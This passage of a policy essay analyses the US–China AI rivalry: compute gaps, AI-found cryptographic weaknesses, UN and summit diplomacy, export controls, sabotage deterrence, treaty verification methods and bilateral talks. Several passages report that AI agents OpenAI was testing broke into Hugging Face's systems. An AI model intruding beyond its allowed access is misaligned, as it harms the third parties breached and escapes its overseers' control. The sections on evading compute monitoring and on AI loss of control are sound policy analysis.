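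Extra compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is about the square root of 3.5. Extra compute also lets a country put more AI to work. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

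These ratios combine all American compute, as if one owner controlled it. If five American companies of equal size shared the nine units, each would have 1.8, less than twice what the Chinese government could assemble by pooling all of China's compute. Parrack also considers this objection.

The best-documented comparison is between individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They used its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the working buildings had as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's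 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They also think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing one site in each country can't show how the countries compare overall. Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asia, which satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show. Still, the result is broadly in line with the national estimates.

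The US lead in compute will probably outlast any lead in models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and thought export controls made Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. China's main advantage is electricity. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but China still has to make or buy enough of them.

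### Weaknesses in cryptography

Even a lead of a few months could matter if the leader found something decisive in that time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

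Much of the internet's cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A state that learned to solve one could read messages or forge the digital signatures that show a payment or a software update is genuine. But it would keep this power only while its targets kept using the weak method. In 1927 British ministers read out intercepted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to one-time pads, which nobody can break if they are used correctly, and Britain could no longer read its diplomatic messages.

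Disclosure only partly ends such an advantage. Senders can protect new messages by changing systems, but the state can still read any messages it recorded before the switch.

Secrecy is also risky for the state that keeps it. American banks and government offices use many of the same public algorithms as everyone else, so if Washington had stayed silent to spy on others, its own networks would have been open to anyone who found the same weakness. As a hypothetical example, a rival with a 10% chance of finding it each month would have a 47% chance of finding it within six months and a 72% chance within a year. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed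 to withstand quantum computers.

The announcement is only weak evidence of a large strategic advantage, because the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. From what they disclosed, an outsider cannot tell whether an attacker could use the weaknesses now or whether they only slightly improve an attack that remains impractical. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

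On the same day, the NSA alone called the discovery of encryption flaws by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If the flaws are usable, a state that knows them may have years to exploit organisations that move more slowly.

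### Followers a few months behind

Chinese laboratories release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Wang thinks American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper limit, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released.

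A lag of this size hardly matters for many purposes. A firm that wants a cheap assistant for its customers can accept a model that is months old more easily than a codebreaker can. Because the weights are open, even an American firm can download a Chinese model.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's economic leadership depends mainly on how widely it adopts general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, and not on whether it invents them or dominates their newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to how well the United States trained ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. Japan similarly dominated parts of electronics in the 1980s without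 overtaking the United States, where computers spread more widely.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best model gives little lasting advantage. That does not necessarily favour China, because Ding has also found that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. The American government accepts part of the argument. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and announced several programmes to help other countries buy American AI in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

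Ding's cases unfolded over decades, because firms had to retrain workers and reorganise factories before they gained much from a new machine. An AI that could replace the best researchers might do much of that reorganising itself. Whether Ding or the AI Futures Project is right therefore depends on how soon such an AI arrives. Ding's cases support his view of the AI of 2026, which people still have to fit into their work, but they will be a poor guide if the forecasts for 2027 are right. The American lead in compute matters either way, since a country needs compute both to invent AI and to use it widely.

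### Summits and the United Nations

Governments began writing international rules for AI before anyone knew how large its advantages would be. In 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. In 2024, the United States led the drafting of a United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI and supported a Council of Europe treaty, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

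The consensus broke at the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President J. D. Vance warned other governments against excessive regulation. British officials complained instead that the declaration was vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

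In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind any state. A month later Kratsios told the United Nations that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", Axios (2025) reported. In New Delhi the following February he justified this by arguing that bureaucracies would hold back AI adoption, that governments could use talk of safety to justify tyrannical control, and that each country should make its own rules.

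Both bodies went ahead. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the dialogue's meeting in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first short assessment, which dealt with a breach that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

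President Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day, 22 September. Several heads of American AI companies had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, but he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted the leading countries to share information about new dangers. New co-chairs are now planning a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

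The United States, the leading power in AI, has so far weakened these bodies by refusing to support them. It has not broken any binding rules on AI, since almost none existed. Its absence matters because the panel needs information held mostly by American companies.

### Export controls

The United States has preferred to write its own rules. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. States already coordinated export controls on dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. The United States acted alone at first, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

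These controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users, and that sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences.

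The controls help preserve the American lead in compute, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips. They may also make a future agreement harder to reach, because Chinese leaders could see any proposed limit on AI as another way to keep China behind.

### Expected advantage or a general retreat

The Trump administration has turned away from international bodies on many subjects, so its rejection of UN rules for AI may have little to do with the technology. It has ordered withdrawals from several global bodies and cut funding for others (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). One was the World Health Organization, whose work doesn't give rivals a strategic advantage. At the United Nations, Trump said that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change (Borenstein, *Is it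 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

Joe Biden's government also expected AI to affect the balance of power and began the chip controls for that reason, but it still worked through the United Nations. When the presidency changed hands, policy towards the United Nations reversed, while the effort to keep the best chips from China continued. Expected advantage is therefore the better explanation for the export controls, and a general distrust of international bodies for the refusals.

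The comparison is imperfect because the agreements of 2023 and 2024 required little of the United States, and AI has become far more capable since then, so a second Biden administration might also have grown more cautious. The two motives also overlap. Nextgov notes that the White House objects to global standards partly because Russia and China could shape them. That is a worry about advantage as well as about institutions. Neither motive explains Britain's refusal in Paris well.

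China supports UN governance, as the advantage view would lead us to expect of a country that is behind. But CSIS points out that China took much the same position at Bletchley and in earlier UN work, and China gives up very little by supporting a dialogue that cannot bind anyone. A limit on the most advanced AI would in any case depend mainly on talks between the United States and China.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

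A state that expects a rival to become permanently dominant has a reason to act before that happens, like the declining state in Fearon's model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that it would sabotage the rival's AI projects, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

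Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, endangers other states whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, its owner may dominate them, and if its owner loses control of the AI, everyone may suffer. Rivals would therefore act before the outcome was known. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because large data centres are hard to hide and defend, each government would expect a bid for dominance to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this standoff already existed. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear how they would respond to a bid and to build data centres far from cities.

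The threat of sabotage works only if rivals know when a bid for dominance is close to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if another state became dominant, that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the other state's project, and that the first state would lose 10 to retaliation. If the project has a 60% chance of success, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, which is more than the loss from retaliation. If the chance is 5%, it prevents an expected loss of only 2.5, which is less.

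Foreign spies would struggle to tell these cases apart, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not say with much confidence how fast the company was progressing. Satellites can show a data center's cooling towers, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI laboratory can keep copies of its model in several places, and a determined government could spread its chips among many sites or bury them. A delay still helps a rival that is only months behind, unless the victim responds by hiding its next project.

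The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak as well. In the Cold War each side threatened to respond to an unmistakable attack, whereas here a state would have to strike first, against work that looks civilian and breaks no law. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee could start a war between nuclear powers, so American leaders might not believe that China would order one. A threat of secret sabotage is easier to believe, but engineers may mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault, and a government that does not know it has been attacked has no reason to hold back.

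A state that is behind in AI may also prefer theft to sabotage, since a stolen model lets it share the advantage. Better security at American laboratories would make theft harder, but it could make sabotage more attractive to China by leaving it with fewer alternatives.

Supporters of the idea can reply that deterrence does not need certainty. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project if it saw even a moderate chance that rivals would wreck it. They can add that governments could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by agreeing on what counts as a bid for dominance and allowing mutual inspections. But two governments that could agree to both would already be close to a treaty, and would have less need to threaten each other's data centres.

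## Whether limits on AI could be verified and kept

Governments could agree to limit AI instead of threatening each other's data centres, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying. AI software belongs in the same group as cyber weapons on Vaynman and Volpe's two measures. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can find them for an attacker, and armies, hospitals and shops all use such models. A treaty that banned only military AI would need inspectors almost everywhere, and they often couldn't tell what a model was for.

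Chips are easier to limit because training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which together use as much electricity as a city. Governments could limit how much computing a project uses, whatever its purpose, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships. This limit would be useful only while dangerous models need a lot of computing.

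### How much computing a limit would allow

Developers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times that much to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

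One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so it would need about 29,000 days to reach the limit. More chips would get there sooner:

- 16 chips: about five years
- 1,000 chips: 29 days
- 100,000 chips: seven hours

The MIRI draft therefore leaves groups of up to 16 such chips alone and puts larger ones under monitoring.

Better algorithms would weaken this limit. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years, and 16 chips could do the five-year job in under eight months. But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so small developers have benefited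 much less. If they are right, a limit on computing would last longer than the eight-month estimate implies.

### Ways of checking

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in 2025 by the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to verify an agreement. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to get past several of these at once. But Baker and colleagues warned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

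In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative inventions, even under cautious assumptions about technology and political will. Verifying some of them would require heavy investment.

| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | What is ready | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
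| Chip accounting | Missing or undeclared chips | Factory output and customers | Sales records, but no shared register | A smaller hidden stock becomes dangerous |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Little | In use | More work fits into sites too small to notice |
| On-chip records | Long training runs on declared chips | Models or data, if the security fails | Some features, not yet secure enough | More and smaller runs need checking |
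| Network taps | Work that differs from the owner's account | Little, if the equipment stays sealed | Not yet built at full scale | More and smaller runs need checking |
| Inspection | Undeclared chips and tampering | Layout, security and staff | Ready once states allow access | More sites to visit |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Whatever the informant knows | Possible now, but unreliable | Small secret projects employ fewer possible informants |

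Chip accounting means following each chip from the factory to the data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so counting new ones is feasible, although China would also have to open the factories that supply Huawei. The existing stock is harder to count. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a government gathered 140,000 missing H100s in one place, it could repeat GPT-4's training in less than a week. A mistake in the first count would matter less each year, though, because chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, whereas hidden plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

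A state can use satellites to look for data centres without the other side's permission. A site with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 is harder to spot because it uses only 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories. Satellites also give only a rough count of the chips at a site. Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had such a wide range that the owner could add tens of thousands of chips and still be within it.

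Records stored on chips could show what the chips had been used for. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would later read the records of a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for each run. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and is secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 100 chips have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, and if they check 500 the chance is over 99%. But the sample will never include chips in an undeclared building, so the method depends on an accurate account of how many chips the country has and where they are.

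The H100 can already produce a signed report on the software it is running. However, researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on other processors, and a government could spend as long as it liked trying to break those on chips in its own buildings. China might also suspect that a monitoring feature in an American chip was spying on it.

Network taps avoid some of these problems because both sides could build them together. A tap records a fingerprint of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors pick a few random moments, and a sealed computer on the site repeats the work that the owner declared for those moments. The inspectors learn only whether the results match the tap's record, much as the scanner at the Soviet missile factory showed which missile was leaving without revealing its design. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines,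 so the test has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might hide something in them.

Training has also become harder to tell from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, which is also what the chips do when customers use the model. Inspectors who saw only power use or traffic volume could easily confuse the two.

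Human inspectors could visit data centres now if governments let them in. But they would learn where the power lines, cooling plants and guards were, which is what a saboteur needs to know. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten to wreck their rivals' data centres, and a government threatened in this way would have good reason to refuse its rival's inspectors.

A ban on research depends most on whistleblowers, because a few people can test a new algorithm on a small number of chips. Whistleblowers may come forward late or never. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, about fifteen years after it expanded. AI may worsen this problem, because a project that uses AI for much of its research needs fewer people who could report it.

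### The time left to respond

Even perfect monitoring may give other states too little time to act. Suppose a government expels the inspectors and starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, on 100,000 declared H100s. The run would take 29 days, but in the earlier example of a breakout clock, an effective response took six months. Nobody knows whether a model trained in a month would give a usable advantage, but a limit on how states use their chips provides little warning if they keep all their chips.

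States could lengthen breakout time by keeping fewer chips or spreading them among several countries. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) examines chips that need a new licence after a set amount of work. Other states could then stop a violation by withholding licences, unless the violator had found a way around the licensing. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down chips that another country's hospitals and banks relied on. A major power would therefore probably accept such chips only if it could veto a shutdown, and it could use the same veto to keep its chips running if it broke the agreement.

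### Proposed agreements

Researchers have proposed very different agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains the MIRI draft. Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single joint laboratory for advanced AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggested an organisation that would certify whole countries, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an alliance of chip-supplying states.

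| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins first | How members benefit | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China | They keep today's AI and avoid a race | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Joint laboratory | Advanced AI development anywhere else | The states that found the laboratory | They share what it produces | Members enforce a moratorium |
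| Certification | Civilian AI that falls below agreed standards | Any willing group of states | They can trade AI products and chips | Loss of certification and trade |
| Chips for Peace | Dangerous AI, through national laws | The United States and its allies | They share the gains from AI | Loss of access to chips |

Certification and Chips for Peace could start without China, which makes them easier to set up, but they would then not address the main rivalry. Certification also excludes military AI, so a government could avoid it by moving its most advanced project into the armed forces. The joint laboratory resembles the Baruch Plan and would raise the same question of who gives up national projects first.

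The MIRI draft limits the two leading powers directly. It would also ban research into more efficient algorithms. Its limit on computing would not last without this ban, but the ban would be the hardest part to verify. The draft's last resort is an attack on another country's data centres, and the threat of one would be no more credible than the threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

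An equal limit would also affect the two countries differently. The United States would give up its lead in models, and China would give up its chance to overtake it. But the United States would keep its roughly nine-to-one lead in compute for running the AI that both already have, and China might object to that as Japan objected to the naval ratios. The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips in return, but more chips would shorten China's breakout time.

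### The companies' proposed slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The company heads who spoke publicly that month wanted a coordinated slowdown, so each firm's restraint would depend on what the others did. A company with an eight-month lead might agree to work at half speed for six months if its rivals slowed down too. It would agree much less readily if they didn't, because it would lose three months of its lead.

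Company leaders cannot bind Chinese laboratories or their own government, and American competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. The Trump administration left companies to decide whether to slow their research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management and said laboratories could slow their research at any time, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Each company can slow its own research, but that does not solve the problem of coordinating with its rivals.

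### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before meeting Xi later that week, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)).

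After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's term for AI. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

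Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. It remains unconfirmed whether officials held the promised session of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's interview after the trip nor the official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions one.

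Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese report is vaguer, quoting Xi only as saying that AI should always remain under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider promise about military operations would be very hard to verify, because an outsider could not tell whether an officer had studied a machine's plan for an hour or approved it in a second.

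In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. The American government wants to keep it that way. Stan reported that Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

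An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick warning could calm them. But the governments have not said what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), who would staff the channel, or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

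Each side also has a reason to report little, because a warning reveals what its models can do and where its security failed. Chow reported that former American officials have recommended the talks partly because they would give the United States insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, a motive that could lead Chinese officials to share less.

### The case for a binding deal

The best argument for a binding deal is that both sides could lose the race. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a government, losing costs it 100, and losing control of the AI would cost both countries 1,000. The leader has a 60% chance of winning if nobody loses control, and a perfectly verified freeze is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If q is the chance of losing control, racing is worth

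(1 − q) × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100) − 1,000q = 20 − 1,020q

The leader refuses the freeze when the chance of losing control is 1%, because racing is then worth 9.8, and accepts it at 5%, when racing is worth −31. Its choice changes at about 2%. For the side with only a 40% chance of winning, racing is worth less than 0 even with no chance of losing control, so that side always prefers a perfect freeze. This would help explain why the country that is behind shows more interest in international rules.

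Imperfect verification makes the freeze less attractive but does not rule it out. If the rival had a 20% chance of cheating undetected and winning, the freeze would be worth −20 to the leader, and the risk of disaster above which the leader should accept it would rise to about 4%. Disagreement over a treaty is therefore largely about how likely a disaster is. A government that puts the risk at 10% should accept a treaty even if inspections are fairly poor, but no inspections will persuade a government that thinks the risk is negligible.

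A deal on chips would also need few members at first. The United States and China have most of the leading AI laboratories, and a handful of other countries make the essential chips and machinery, so governments would have a better starting point than they had with land mines or drones.

### The case against

The strongest practical objection is that there may be too little time. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and engineers are unlikely to have finished and tested the more discreet monitoring equipment by then. A treaty signed before the equipment is ready would have to rely on satellites, chip records and human inspectors, and inspectors are the method governments find hardest to accept. Negotiations could also be slow, since the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants took seven years to negotiate.

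A strict limit would also increase the advantage a state could gain by cheating. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would matter little if rivals were using millions, but it could be decisive if they had all stopped. A freeze would delay any benefits AI could bring to medicine and economic growth, and it would give governments close control over a technology that their citizens use every day. Baker and colleagues themselves wanted safeguards against abuse of that control.

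These objections are more serious for a full halt than for a limit on the largest training runs. Such a limit would need a register of chips, checks on large declared data centres and a plan for responding within weeks. Developers could still improve smaller models and find better algorithms, so the limit would slow the contest but not end it. Even this limit is not achievable while the American government rejects international control. But governments could start counting chips before they agree on any limit, and counting will get harder the longer they wait, because factories add millions of chips each year and buyers spread them among more countries.
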